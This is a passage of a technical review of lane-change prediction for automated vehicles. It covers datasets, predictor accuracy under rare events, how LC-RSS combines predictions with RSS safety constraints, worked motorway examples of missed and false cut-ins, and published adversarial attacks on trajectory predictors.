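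They also made eight test drives on public roads in Ulm, with a second vehicle deliberately provoking dangerous situations. To make such situations easier to create, they added 0.3 seconds to the response times, raising them to 0.789 seconds for local planning and 0.87 seconds for the server. Seven times, a guarded situation became safe again and the vehicle did not have to switch. Six times, it became dangerous after the vehicle had prepared its own planner. In the remaining four cases, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous, and the vehicle had to take over without preparation.

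## LC-RSS and the use of learned lane-change prediction

RSS allows an ego vehicle to slow down before a neighbouring vehicle has broken any rule, but it doesn't specify when. Human drivers often ease off as soon as a car in the next lane closes on a slow lorry, because they expect the car to pull out. Lane-change predictors are trained on recorded traffic to anticipate such moves. LC-RSS, a lane-change extension of RSS published in 2024, uses such predictions to plan the ego vehicle's own lane changes. The benefit such a design can offer depends on how early the predictions come and how often they are correct.

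### Recorded traffic and its labels

Many predictors learn from traffic filmed from above. The NGSIM dataset comes from cameras overlooking two Californian freeways, and highD from drones over German motorways. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that highD covers more than 110,000 vehicles, about 45,000 km of driving and around 5,600 complete lane changes, with position errors below 10 centimetres. On the road, other vehicles often block the view of a car's own sensors, so a predictor will probably do worse there than on these recordings.

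Training a lane-change predictor requires a definition of when a lane change begins. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the start at the point where a vehicle is at least 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane and then keeps moving the same way for at least half a second. The change is complete once the vehicle is entirely inside the new lane and does not move back during the following second. Each training example pairs a stretch of past motion with a label: left change, right change or no change within a prediction horizon of one, two or three seconds. A longer horizon gives the planner more time, but the signs are weaker and harder to distinguish from ordinary lane keeping, since drivers who are staying in their lane also drift by 20 centimetres.

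Other researchers, including Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, count back from the moment when the vehicle reaches the lane marking. This changes what "one second ahead" means. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to cover before its side touches the marking. At an average sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, that takes 1.7 seconds, so the car is already moving sideways one second before it reaches the marking.

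The test data must also be separate from the training data. Two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. Manzour and colleagues therefore split the data by whole recordings. *DNC-IMM* (2026), a study of early lane-change recognition, does the same, using 43 highD recordings for training, 5 for validation and 12 for testing.

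### Inputs and model types

The inputs usually describe both the vehicle and the traffic around it. Shi and colleagues use the vehicle's speed, acceleration and heading, its position within the lane, the distances and relative speeds of its neighbours, and the free space in each adjacent lane. They also calculate how these values are changing. For a signal z with a danger threshold θ, they fit a straight line to the recent values and estimate the time left before the signal reaches the threshold:

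time to threshold = (z − θ) / (−slope of z)

If the gap to the car ahead is 30 metres and shrinks by 4 metres every second, it will reach a threshold of 10 metres in five seconds. This gives the driver a reason to change lanes that the 30-metre gap alone would not reveal. Information about how gaps change helped most near motorway entries and exits. On exiD, a dataset recorded there, the full model beat a decision-tree model with static inputs by about seven percentage points when predicting three seconds ahead.

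The earliest predictors were rules under which a driver changes lanes if the gaps in front and behind are large enough. Later ones learned from data, many using a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes the recorded motion one time step at a time and updates a running memory, using learned gates to control what it adds and removes. A transformer instead compares all the time steps and vehicles with one another directly, using learned weights to determine how much each one affects the result.

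*KnowLCP* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) combines two transformers, one for the manoeuvre category and one for the path. It adds measures of collision risk, a path calculated from the equations of vehicle motion, and an estimate of how strongly the driver intends to change lanes. Removing the collision-risk measures reduced the share of left lane changes that the model detected in highD from 97.6% to 91.8%.

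Learned components can also improve an older method, the interacting multiple model filter, which runs a separate motion model for each manoeuvre and gives more weight to whichever best fits the observed movement. In *DNC-IMM*, a neural network uses the traffic situation to correct the fit of each model and the assumed chance of switching between manoeuvres. The output is still a probability for each of the three manoeuvres.

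### Accuracy and lead time

Precision is the share of predicted lane changes that take place, so false alarms lower it. Missed lane changes lower recall, which is the share of real lane changes that the model predicts. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for left changes, right changes and lane keeping.

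On highD, Lu and colleagues report a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 97.6% for left changes, with nearly the same figures for right changes. In their comparison, an LSTM from 2020 reached about 70% on both measures for left changes, and an earlier transformer-based predictor reached 89.0% precision and 88.2% recall. The model that Lu, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving* scored slightly lower than the transformer-based predictor.

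The way the task is defined may inflate these scores. Each lane-change sample runs from two seconds before the manoeuvre starts until four seconds after, and the model uses three seconds of history to forecast three seconds of motion. If the history comes from the first half of the sample, it includes the first second of the lane change. Differences in set-up also make it risky to rank model types across papers. For example, Manzour and colleagues list a decision-tree model from 2022 with an F1 score of 95.2% on highD two seconds ahead, far above the LSTM in the other comparison.

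Scores at several lead times are more useful to the designer of a planner.

| Macro F1 score | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzour and colleagues, highD | 96.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, highD | 95.1% | 92.6% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues, exiD | 93.9% | 90.7% | 85.3% | – | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Manzour and colleagues average the score over each one-second interval before the vehicle reaches the lane marking, while Shi and colleagues ask whether a lane change will occur within the stated horizon. In both cases the score falls as the lead time grows, and it falls faster near entries and exits.

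A second experiment by Manzour and colleagues suggests that the high scores come from sideways movement already under way. They moved the reference point from the lane marking to the moment before the vehicle began to move sideways, and retrained the model. Macro F1 was 78.5% in the last second before that moment and 78.0% four to five seconds before it. Leaving out sideways speed and acceleration made little difference, as expected if there was little sideways movement to measure.

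Guessing among three equally common classes would score about 33%, so a score of 78% shows that the traffic situation alone is a useful guide to what a driver will do. For example, when Manzour and colleagues changed the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical", their model's probability of a lane change rose by about 45 percentage points. The improvement from 78% to 96% comes largely from observing a vehicle that has already begun to change lanes. The planner must therefore choose between an early prediction that is often wrong and a later one that is dependable, and a single headline score does not show this trade-off.

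### Why rare lane changes make accuracy misleading

Manzour and colleagues tested their model on 50,000 samples of each class. Balancing the classes stops the common one from dominating the score, but lane changes are much rarer in real traffic. In highD, there are about 51 complete lane changes for every 1,000 vehicles. A predictor runs continuously, so it also matters how often a lane change is about to begin, which is rarer still. The recorded vehicles covered about 8 km per lane change, or around 268 seconds of driving at 30 m/s. A lane change therefore begins within the next three seconds at only about 11 of every 1,000 moments.

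Suppose a predictor detects 95% of lane changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 lane changes and 1,000 other cases.

| 1,000 cases from | Lane changes | Detected | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Accuracy of always answering "keep lane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced test set | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 50% |
| highD, counted by vehicle | 51 | 48 | 47 | 51% | 95% |
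| highD, counted by moment | 11 | 10 | 49 | 17% | 99% |

The predictor's overall accuracy is 95% in every row. In the last row, five out of six warnings are false, and a program that never predicts a lane change would be more accurate but miss every cut-in. highD's count leaves out lane changes only partly in view, so the true lane-change rate is higher. If it were twice as high, about three in ten warnings would be right. False alarms also tend to come in runs, because a vehicle wrongly flagged at one moment is usually still flagged a tenth of a second later. The 49 false alarms would therefore amount to fewer than 49 separate episodes of needless caution.

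Balanced training data distort the predicted probabilities too. If a model trained on equal numbers of lane changes and non-changes gives a 90% probability of a change, the evidence favours a change by nine to one. On the road, the prior odds of a change are about 11 to 989. Multiplying them by nine gives 99 to 989, which is a probability of about 9%. A planner that uses the raw output as a probability would brake far too often.

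Engineers can correct for this by rescaling the output or raising the warning threshold, but a higher threshold also means more missed lane changes. The right mix of training examples is uncertain, and Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied it in *LSTM-based lane change prediction using Waymo open motion dataset* to see how robust their predictor was.

### How LC-RSS uses the predictions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LC-RSS*, argue that automated vehicles still depend on human drivers for lane-change decisions in complex traffic because people can estimate surrounding drivers' intentions in advance. Their planner is meant to do the same, using a predictor to anticipate lane changes by several surrounding vehicles. The planner recommends a lane-change trajectory for the ego vehicle that accounts for its interactions with those vehicles, realistic limits on position, and fuel consumption.

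On a three-lane road, an ego vehicle in the right lane and a car level with it in the left lane may both try to move into the empty space between them. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres wide, the sides of the two cars start 5.2 metres apart and would meet in 2.6 seconds if both moved across at 1 m/s. Under RSS, both cars must stop their sideways movement once the lateral distance becomes unsafe, which may leave them side by side, straddling lane markings. An ego vehicle that predicts the other car's move can wait or aim for a different gap.

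The safety constraints in LC-RSS come from the RSS model as it appears in IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard on the assumptions that automated vehicles make about other road users. According to the paper's abstract, adding the predictions "could enhance the safety constraints". There are two quite different ways to connect a prediction to such a constraint. Let d be the RSS minimum distance to a neighbour, and p the predicted probability that the neighbour will change lanes. A designer could require:

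- gap ≥ d + e(p), where e(p) is an extra distance that grows with p and is never negative; or
- gap ≥ d only when p is above some threshold, so that the planner ignores neighbours it expects to stay in their lanes.

By the first section's distinction, the first rule adds caution and the second replaces an assumption. Only the second rule can therefore leave the automated vehicle without the RSS distance when a neighbouring vehicle changes lanes unexpectedly.

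The word "enhance" suggests the first rule. Qiu and colleagues cite LC-RSS as an example of using intention prediction to reduce risk in advance, which fits that reading. However, the abstract does not specify whether a prediction can relax a constraint, and it mentions no test with wrong predictions. Both points are essential to any safety claim for the method.

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues found that planning with predictions made the ego vehicle's recommended trajectory safer and also raised the speed of urban traffic. The abstract gives no figures for either gain. The combination needs an explanation, since keeping more distance usually slows traffic. Traffic might flow faster because vehicles abandon fewer lane changes halfway, which would be harmless. It might also flow faster because vehicles accept smaller gaps when they expect their neighbours to stay in their lanes, in which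 case safety would depend on the predictor. One could test this by giving the planner a "keep lane" prediction for every neighbour, whether or not it is correct, and checking whether any distance falls below the RSS minimum.

### A predictor from the same research group

Four of the six people who developed LC-RSS also built a lane-change predictor, and its error rates show what a planner of this kind might face. The predictor, described in *Direction Convolutional LSTM Network* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, uses only the observed vehicle's sideways position over about five and a half seconds, ending two seconds before the lane change. It leaves out data on surrounding vehicles because earlier work had linked that information to frequent false alarms.

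The model processes this track in two ways. It cuts the track into 28 overlapping segments and applies a Fourier transform to each, which separates slow drift from quick weaving. An LSTM then processes the resulting sequence. In parallel, the model arranges the positions in a 28-by-28 grid for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which is good at telling left from right. A final layer combines the two results.

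On NGSIM data, the model correctly classified 91.3% of left changes, 94.1% of right changes and 90.7% of lane-keeping cases. An LSTM that did use the surrounding vehicles scored between 85% and 88% on each class at the same lead time. Zhao and colleagues extracted 401 left changes and set aside 17% of their samples for testing, so the 91.3% figure is based on about 68 cases. One more error would lower it by about 1.5 percentage points.

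The model mistook 9.3% of lane-keeping cases for lane changes. At that rate, the 989 uneventful moments in the last row of the earlier table would produce about 92 false alarms, compared with roughly ten correct warnings. Lane changes may be more frequent on the Californian roads than in highD, but probably not by enough for correct warnings to outnumber false alarms. In a planner that only adds caution, most of these false alarms would make the ego vehicle postpone a lane change it could have made safely.

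A predictor that relies on sideways position also has little information until the other vehicle starts to move sideways. Zhao and colleagues accept that surrounding traffic helps to predict whether a driver will change lanes, though they found it unnecessary for predicting the direction. In the later experiment by Manzour and colleagues, the predictor scored 78% before any sideways movement, which suggests that ignoring surrounding vehicles loses several seconds of possible warning.

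### Braking or changing lanes on a prediction

An October 2026 study measured what a few seconds of warning can be worth. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, used CARLA, a driving simulator, to stage a dangerous cut-in. A car in the right lane catches up with a slower vehicle and pulls out towards the ego vehicle in the next lane. The ego vehicle responds in one of three ways:

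- Reactive driving takes the other car into account only after it has entered the ego vehicle's lane.
- Anticipatory braking slows the ego vehicle as soon as the predictor expects the cut-in.
- Lateral avoidance moves the ego vehicle into a free third lane on the same prediction.

The predictor uses 12 inputs, including sideways speed and acceleration, position relative to the lane marking, and the time to collision with five surrounding vehicles. It turns these inputs into descriptive categories and estimates the most probable manoeuvre from patterns learned on highD and a second dataset. Once the predictor outputs a lane change, the planner treats the other car as if it were already in its new lane.

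The planner then scores the risk in each lane by adding up 1/TTC for the relevant vehicles there, where TTC is the time to collision. It chooses the available lane with the lowest score. A vehicle two seconds from collision adds 0.5 to the score, and one ten seconds away adds 0.1. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane, a standard car-following model sets its acceleration.

In the paper's run, the prediction came about 2.5 seconds before the other car crossed the marking. The reactive vehicle began to brake 0.97 seconds before impact and crashed. The two predictive vehicles responded about 3.5 seconds before the time of that crash, and neither collided. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² for the extra 2.5 seconds would slow a predictive vehicle by 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) before the reactive vehicle began to brake.

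| In the three seconds before the reactive crash | Reactive driving | Anticipatory braking | Lateral avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Collision | No collision | No collision |
| Peak deceleration | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.13 m/s² | 0.13 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |
| Peak forward jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 11.9 m/s³ | 4.1 m/s³ | 1.1 m/s³ |
| Average acceleration, weighted for human sensitivity | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

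Changing lanes was by far the gentlest response, but it needs an empty lane. Manzour and colleagues tested it on a three-lane road and the two braking strategies on two-lane roads, so the comparison partly reflects the benefit of having a lane to move into. Early braking was smoother than late braking but hardly more comfortable on the weighted measure, because it lasted longer. Both braking values fall in the overlap between the "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable" ranges of the international standard for whole-body vibration. A false alarm could cause passengers the same discomfort unnecessarily.

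The evidence is thin. Each strategy had three runs, and the published figures come from one representative run of each. The other car cut in every time, so the study contains no false alarms, and it reports no missed predictions. The reactive baseline is also weak, since it does not respond to a car drifting towards the marking until the car has entered the lane. A simple rule that reacted to sideways movement would have recovered some of the 2.5 seconds without learning, but the study does not measure how much.

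The design has no separate safety envelope like that of RSS. If the predictor missed the cut-in, the ego vehicle would respond to the other car only once that car had entered its lane, as in the reactive run that ended in a collision. A false alarm could cause needless braking. It could also lead the planner to underestimate the risk in the other car's current lane, because the planner assigns the car to its predicted lane and may no longer count it in the lane where it still is.

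The risk score can also omit a hazard even when every prediction is right. It counts only vehicles on a closing course, so a car directly alongside at the same speed adds nothing to the score for its lane. The planner's lane-availability check has to rule out a lane change in such cases, but the paper does not explain how that check works. RSS would still require a safe lateral distance between the two cars.

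## A worked motorway example of lane-change prediction errors

In the simulation by Manzour and colleagues, the ego vehicle that drove without predictions did not respond to the other car until that car had entered the lane, and crashed. A safety envelope would have made the ego vehicle respond sooner, though not necessarily soon enough. The example below tests this with a new calculation that uses invented but plausible values.

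Two cars drive side by side at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a three-lane motorway. The ego vehicle is in the middle lane and the adjacent vehicle is on its left. Each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and each keeps to the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, so the gap between their sides is 1.7 metres. The response time ρ is 0.5 seconds, the limit on sideways acceleration is 0.2 m/s², the minimum sideways braking is 0.8 m/s² and the margin μ is 0.1 metres.

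The lateral formula from the section on RSS then gives these safe gaps:

| Part of the safe gap | Neither car drifts | Adjacent vehicle drifts over at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent vehicle's movement during the response time | 0.03 m | 0.53 m |
| Adjacent vehicle's movement while correcting | 0.01 m | 0.76 m |
| Ego vehicle's own possible movement | 0.03 m | 0.03 m |
| Margin μ | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
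| Safe gap (from unrounded values) | 0.16 m | 1.41 m |

While both cars drive straight, the gap between them is about ten times what they need. A sideways drift of 1 m/s uses up most of that surplus.

### The missed cut-in

Suppose the predictor outputs "keep lane" but the adjacent vehicle moves over at a steady 1 m/s. After 0.29 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 1.41 metres and the envelope flags the situation as dangerous. The cars will touch 1.41 seconds later. The wrong forecast does not delay this alarm, because the envelope depends only on measured positions and speeds.

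If the other driver notices and makes the proper response, the cars end up 0.29 metres apart. If the driver keeps coming, the ego vehicle has to avoid the collision alone. After a half-second response time, it has 0.91 seconds left to brake. At 6 m/s², it falls back by ½ × 6 × 0.91² = 2.5 metres relative to the other car, but it needs 4.5 metres to clear a car exactly alongside, so the two collide side to side. Falling back 4.5 metres in that time would take almost 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. If the other car had started at least two metres further ahead, braking at 6 m/s² would have been enough.

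Braking at 6 m/s² from the moment of the alarm would gain 6.0 metres and avoid the crash. If the ego vehicle waits until the other driver's response time has run out, as a literal reading of RSS allows, and then takes its own half-second to respond, it gains only 0.5 metres.

A real car also needs time to build up sideways speed. If the adjacent vehicle accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² until it reaches 1 m/s, the alarm comes 1.28 seconds before contact and braking gains 1.8 metres.

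The ego vehicle might still avoid the collision by steering. *ScenePilot*, the method for generating critical test scenes, is based on the idea that a collision that is unavoidable along one axis may be avoidable along the other. In the example, an ego vehicle that steered away at 2 m/s² after its response time would match the other car's sideways speed with 0.66 metres to spare. However, it would need a free lane on its right and would exceed the 0.2 m/s² that RSS allows in a legal evasive manoeuvre with these values. At that limit, it would move only 10 centimetres before contact.

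None of this contradicts the no-collision proof, because the driver who kept drifting broke the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a vehicle that never causes an accident and can compensate for "reasonable mistakes" by others, but they did not claim that it could avoid a collision with every careless driver.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at a wider range of crashes. They trained simulated vehicles to collide with an automated one, then checked whether three reference models, one of them RSS, would have avoided each crash. In scenes from city streets, RSS would have avoided 97.1% of the crashes, and 2.2% would have happened under all three models. The training favoured avoidable crashes, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real cut-ins are avoidable. The difference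 between road types is more informative. The main reference model, which responds by braking, would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes on city streets but 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to sideways conflicts, which are harder to resolve by braking.

Even a predictor that is accurate on average can miss such a move, because the warning signs may be tiny. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) took 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle in a driving simulator. They altered the turning car's acceleration and steering so that it would hit the automated vehicle while its path up to that point still looked harmless. With realistic control changes, the observed path moved by no more than 5 to 7 centimetres on average. About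 72% of the altered paths led to a collision, but only about 2% of the predictor's forecasts showed one.

The predictor made these forecasts at most 1.2 seconds before impact, close to the 1.4 seconds in the motorway example. Schumann and colleagues measured the forecasts but did not simulate the automated vehicle's response. They consider failing to predict a collision far more dangerous than falsely predicting one, which would normally cause only unnecessary braking.

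### What a two-second warning adds

Now suppose the predictor correctly warns of the cut-in two seconds before the drift begins. Contact is then 3.7 seconds away. If the ego vehicle brakes at a gentle 1.5 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it falls back by ½ × 1.5 × 3.7² = 10.3 metres. Even with a half-second delay, it falls back 7.7 metres, so the other car moves into an empty space in front of it.

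Without the delay, the ego vehicle is then 5.8 metres behind the other car and 5.6 m/s slower. With the braking values from the earlier car-following example, RSS would require a gap of about 10 metres. The gap reaches that distance within a second because the car in front is pulling away.

The prediction therefore adds time that the envelope cannot, because the envelope triggers an alarm only after movement has begun. Using both can also prevent a collision when neither response would be enough alone. If the ego vehicle only eases off the accelerator on the warning, slowing at 0.5 m/s², and then brakes at 6 m/s² once the envelope requires it, it gains 5.7 metres, enough to clear the other car.

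This calculation assumes that the planner makes good use of a correct prediction. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* by running the same planners in simulation with their usual predictions, with the other road users' true future movements, and with no predictions. They scored the driving from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and other qualities.

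| Planner and scenes | Usual predictions | Perfect predictions | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, ordinary scenes | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 |
| DIPP, ordinary scenes | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 |
| DTPP, ordinary scenes | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| DIPP, difficult scenes | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DTPP, difficult scenes | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that assumes other vehicles will hold their speed, while DIPP and DTPP use learned predictions. Every planner performed worse when Distelzweig and colleagues removed the predictions, but they did this by replacing future positions with zeros, which may have misled the planners as well as depriving them of information. Perfect predictions barely improved the overall score and sometimes lowered it. They did reduce DTPP's collisions in the difficult scenes, which the overall score doesn't show, but there were only 80 of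 those scenes.

They suspect that the planners consider too few good options. In one scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners they compared proposed a lane change. When they added lane-changing paths to PDM-Closed's options, its score in the difficult scenes rose from about 42 to 64. Likewise, in the motorway example, a warning is of little use to a planner whose options don't include slowing down early.

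Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, changed predictions inside trained driving models. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a vehicle's expected position from a network's internal activity. They then altered that activity, either to make the model predict a neighbour in the ego vehicle's path or to correct a mistaken prediction. The ego vehicle's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model that imitated recorded drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for one that predicts the movements of several vehicles.

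Predictions about neighbours therefore affect the plan, but in almost four cases in ten changing them made no visible difference. Only 34 of the 181 cases tested a correction, and the plans came from probes, so the vehicles did not drive them.

### The right manoeuvre at the wrong time

A predictor can name the right manoeuvre and still be too late. In the example, gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² gains the following distances before contact:

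| Braking begins | Time until contact | Distance gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s before the drift | 3.7 s | 10.3 m |
| 1 s before the drift | 2.7 s | 5.5 m |
| As the drift begins | 1.7 s | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 s after the drift begins | 1.2 s | 1.1 m |

The ego vehicle needs 4.5 metres, so gentle braking must start at least 0.75 seconds before the drift. If gentle braking starts at the same time as the drift and the envelope then adds hard braking, the total is only 4.0 metres. A benchmark might count all four predictions as correct.

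Jeon and colleagues found signs of such lateness in simulated collisions. In the imitation model, the probes showed only a weak and diffuse response to the vehicle about to collide with the ego vehicle until the last ten steps, or one second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern over far fewer collisions. These cases all ended in collisions, so they do not show how promptly the models recognise danger in general. But one second is too short for the motorway example, where braking at 6 m/s² with no delay would gain only three metres.

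Slow software causes the same problem. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* found that driving performance depends on a trade-off between a predictor's accuracy and its computing speed. In the example, each extra tenth of a second before braking shrinks the gap by about half a metre, whether the ego vehicle brakes gently with two seconds' warning or hard in response to the envelope's alarm.

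A warning can also come too early. If the adjacent vehicle has not moved over after a few seconds, the planner may drop the warning and bring the ego vehicle back alongside. If the adjacent vehicle then cuts in, the ego vehicle is in the same position as if the predictor had missed the lane change. Staying a car's length or two behind would be safer, though other drivers might move into the space.

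### False alarms and the cars around the ego vehicle

Now suppose the adjacent vehicle never changes lanes. The ego vehicle brakes for two seconds before the predictor withdraws its warning, and a third car is following. If the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard down to the ego vehicle's new speed, the gap between them shrinks by:

lost gap = speed lost by the ego vehicle × reaction time of the driver behind

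| Response to the false alarm | Speed lost in 2 s | Gap lost behind |
|---|---|---|
| Easing off at 0.5 m/s² | 1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² | 3 m/s | 4.5 m |
| Hard braking at 6 m/s² | 12 m/s | 18 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 metres and avoids a collision in all three cases. At half a second, the gap is 15 metres, and hard braking causes a crash. RSS does not prevent this crash because it only requires the front car to keep its braking within a_max,brake. The driver who followed too closely is responsible, but the ego vehicle's passengers are still in the crash.

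False alarms are also common. At the rates calculated in the previous section, five out of six warnings would be false, which is a good reason for the vehicle to ease off first and brake hard only if the safety envelope requires it.

Simulations can be badly wrong about what happens behind the ego vehicle. *AETHER* (2026), a test system built from recorded drives, compared traffic that repeats its recorded movements with traffic that reacts. With recorded movements, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because another vehicle drove into an ego vehicle that had left its original path. Of the collisions that were not the planner's fault, 98% were from behind, and only 6% followed ego braking above 4 m/s². When the other vehicles could react, these collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Replay therefore exaggerates the danger of slowing down, but reactive traffic may understate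 it, because nobody has checked whether the simulated followers in *AETHER* brake as real drivers do.

Small differences in a neighbouring car's path can cause a false alarm. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest change that would make a predictor forecast the wrong manoeuvre, such as a turn for a car that was going straight. The search needed only the predictor's outputs, and it succeeded in 41% to 81% of attempts with changes of less than 0.45 metres. These figures do not measure how a vehicle would respond to the wrong forecast. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found the same limitation in most of the 17 papers it covered, because they reported displacement errors, which do not show the effect on the driving system.

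A few studies trace prediction errors through to the vehicle's driving. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the first work on adversarial attacks against trajectory prediction, warned that they could cause hard braking. In the *AdvDO* simulations by Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), such attacks caused the vehicle to leave the road or hit other vehicles. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Cao, Xu and colleagues retrained a predictor on these attacks. When tested with a planner, the retrained predictor led to far fewer collisions and departures from the road, but its performance on ordinary data fell by 3%.

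Swerving away from a falsely predicted cut-in moves the danger to the other side. Suppose a car is level with the ego vehicle in the right-hand lane, also 1.7 metres away. If the ego vehicle moves right at 1 m/s, the situation becomes dangerous after 0.29 seconds. The ego vehicle must then stop moving sideways, and by the time it does, it is 0.29 metres from the other car and already across the lane marking. The envelope prevents a collision between the two cars as long as the driver on the right does not drift or panic. A planner that checked the right-hand gap before steering would not have started the manoeuvre.

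### The neighbour expected to yield

The ego vehicle's lane changes depend on a different kind of prediction. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s and plans to move into the left lane, where a car 40 metres behind is travelling at 30 m/s. The predictor forecasts that this car will slow down and let the ego vehicle in.

With the braking values used earlier (6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car), RSS requires 56 metres at these speeds. If the envelope checks the prediction, the ego vehicle must wait to see whether the other driver slows down. If the driver slows to 25 m/s at 1.5 m/s², the gap shrinks to 31.7 metres after 3.3 seconds, but the required distance falls to 30.0 metres, so the lane change becomes permissible. If the driver does not slow down, the ego vehicle stays in its lane, loses some time and, at worst, misses its exit.

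If the prediction replaces the envelope's assumption, the ego vehicle starts to move over at once. It enters the other car's path after 1.7 seconds, and if that car has not slowed, the gap is then 31.5 metres. Usually nothing serious follows, because a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds can avoid a collision by braking at about 0.5 m/s². But if traffic ahead forces the ego vehicle to brake at 8 m/s² just after it moves over, the car behind cannot stop in time. Even if its driver reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of about 50 km/h. Such a design could complete many lane changes safely before hard braking like this showed that the gap was too short.

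With a shorter gap, the lane change could cause a collision without a second event. If the car had been only 15 metres behind, it would have been 6.5 metres away when the ego vehicle entered its path, and would have hit the ego vehicle 1.3 seconds later unless the car's driver braked very hard.

RSS allows lane changes that make other drivers slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a rule against affecting others over-cautious, because a vehicle that followed it would block traffic. The safe distance they require gives the driver behind enough room to respond, without relying on courtesy the driver has not yet shown.

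Yielding is also hard to learn from recordings. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) explains that the ego vehicle's behaviour influences the vehicles around it, but vehicles in a fixed dataset can only repeat their recorded motion. A driver who made room for one car in a recording might not have done so for a car that approached more abruptly.

### When predictor and envelope share a tracking error

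An envelope protects against wrong forecasts only if the measurements it uses are right. In most designs, the same tracking software supplies positions and speeds to both the predictor and the envelope. This software smooths noisy measurements, so it can lag when a car suddenly starts to move sideways.

Suppose the adjacent vehicle is again drifting over at 1 m/s, but the tracker estimates its speed at 0.5 m/s and places it 0.3 metres too far away. The predictor treats the movement as ordinary weaving. For a drift of 0.5 m/s, the envelope requires a gap of only 0.63 metres. When the measured gap shrinks to that distance, the true gap is 0.33 metres. The vehicles will collide in a third of a second, which is less than the response time, so the ego vehicle does not brake before the collision.

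| Tracking error | Alarm before contact | Distance gained by braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 s | 2.5 m |
| Position wrong by 0.3 m | 1.11 s | 1.1 m |
| Speed wrong by 0.5 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.05 m |
| Both | 0.33 s | None |

If these errors have known limits, designers can allow for them by assuming that the other car is 0.3 metres closer and drifting 0.5 m/s faster than measured. This restores the alarm at 1.41 seconds. The required gap beside a car that appears to drive straight rises from 0.16 to 0.93 metres, which still fits between the lanes. But a car that is actually drifting at only 0.5 m/s would trigger the alarm at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object, so that one error is less likely to affect the whole system.

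Two studies caused such sensing errors deliberately. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how pieces of cardboard beside a parked car distorted its shape in the lidar data. The detector located the car in the wrong place, and the predictor then forecast that it would drive into the automated vehicle's path. In a test on 100 recorded scenes, each at four speeds, more than half of the 400 plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

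The researchers then used a real test car at 5 and 10 km/h. The planned path shifted by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials, and the examples they show involved emergency braking. When they moved the test car's route a metre to the right, the planner in one example chose a lane change, so a sensing error had led to a false alarm and then a swerve. Cardboard at random positions had no such effect in ten trials, which suggests that roadside clutter would rarely cause these errors by chance. The most recent position influenced the predictor most, so a brief error can be enough to distort its prediction. A check for physically impossible changes of heading caught 44.5% of the attacked scenes.

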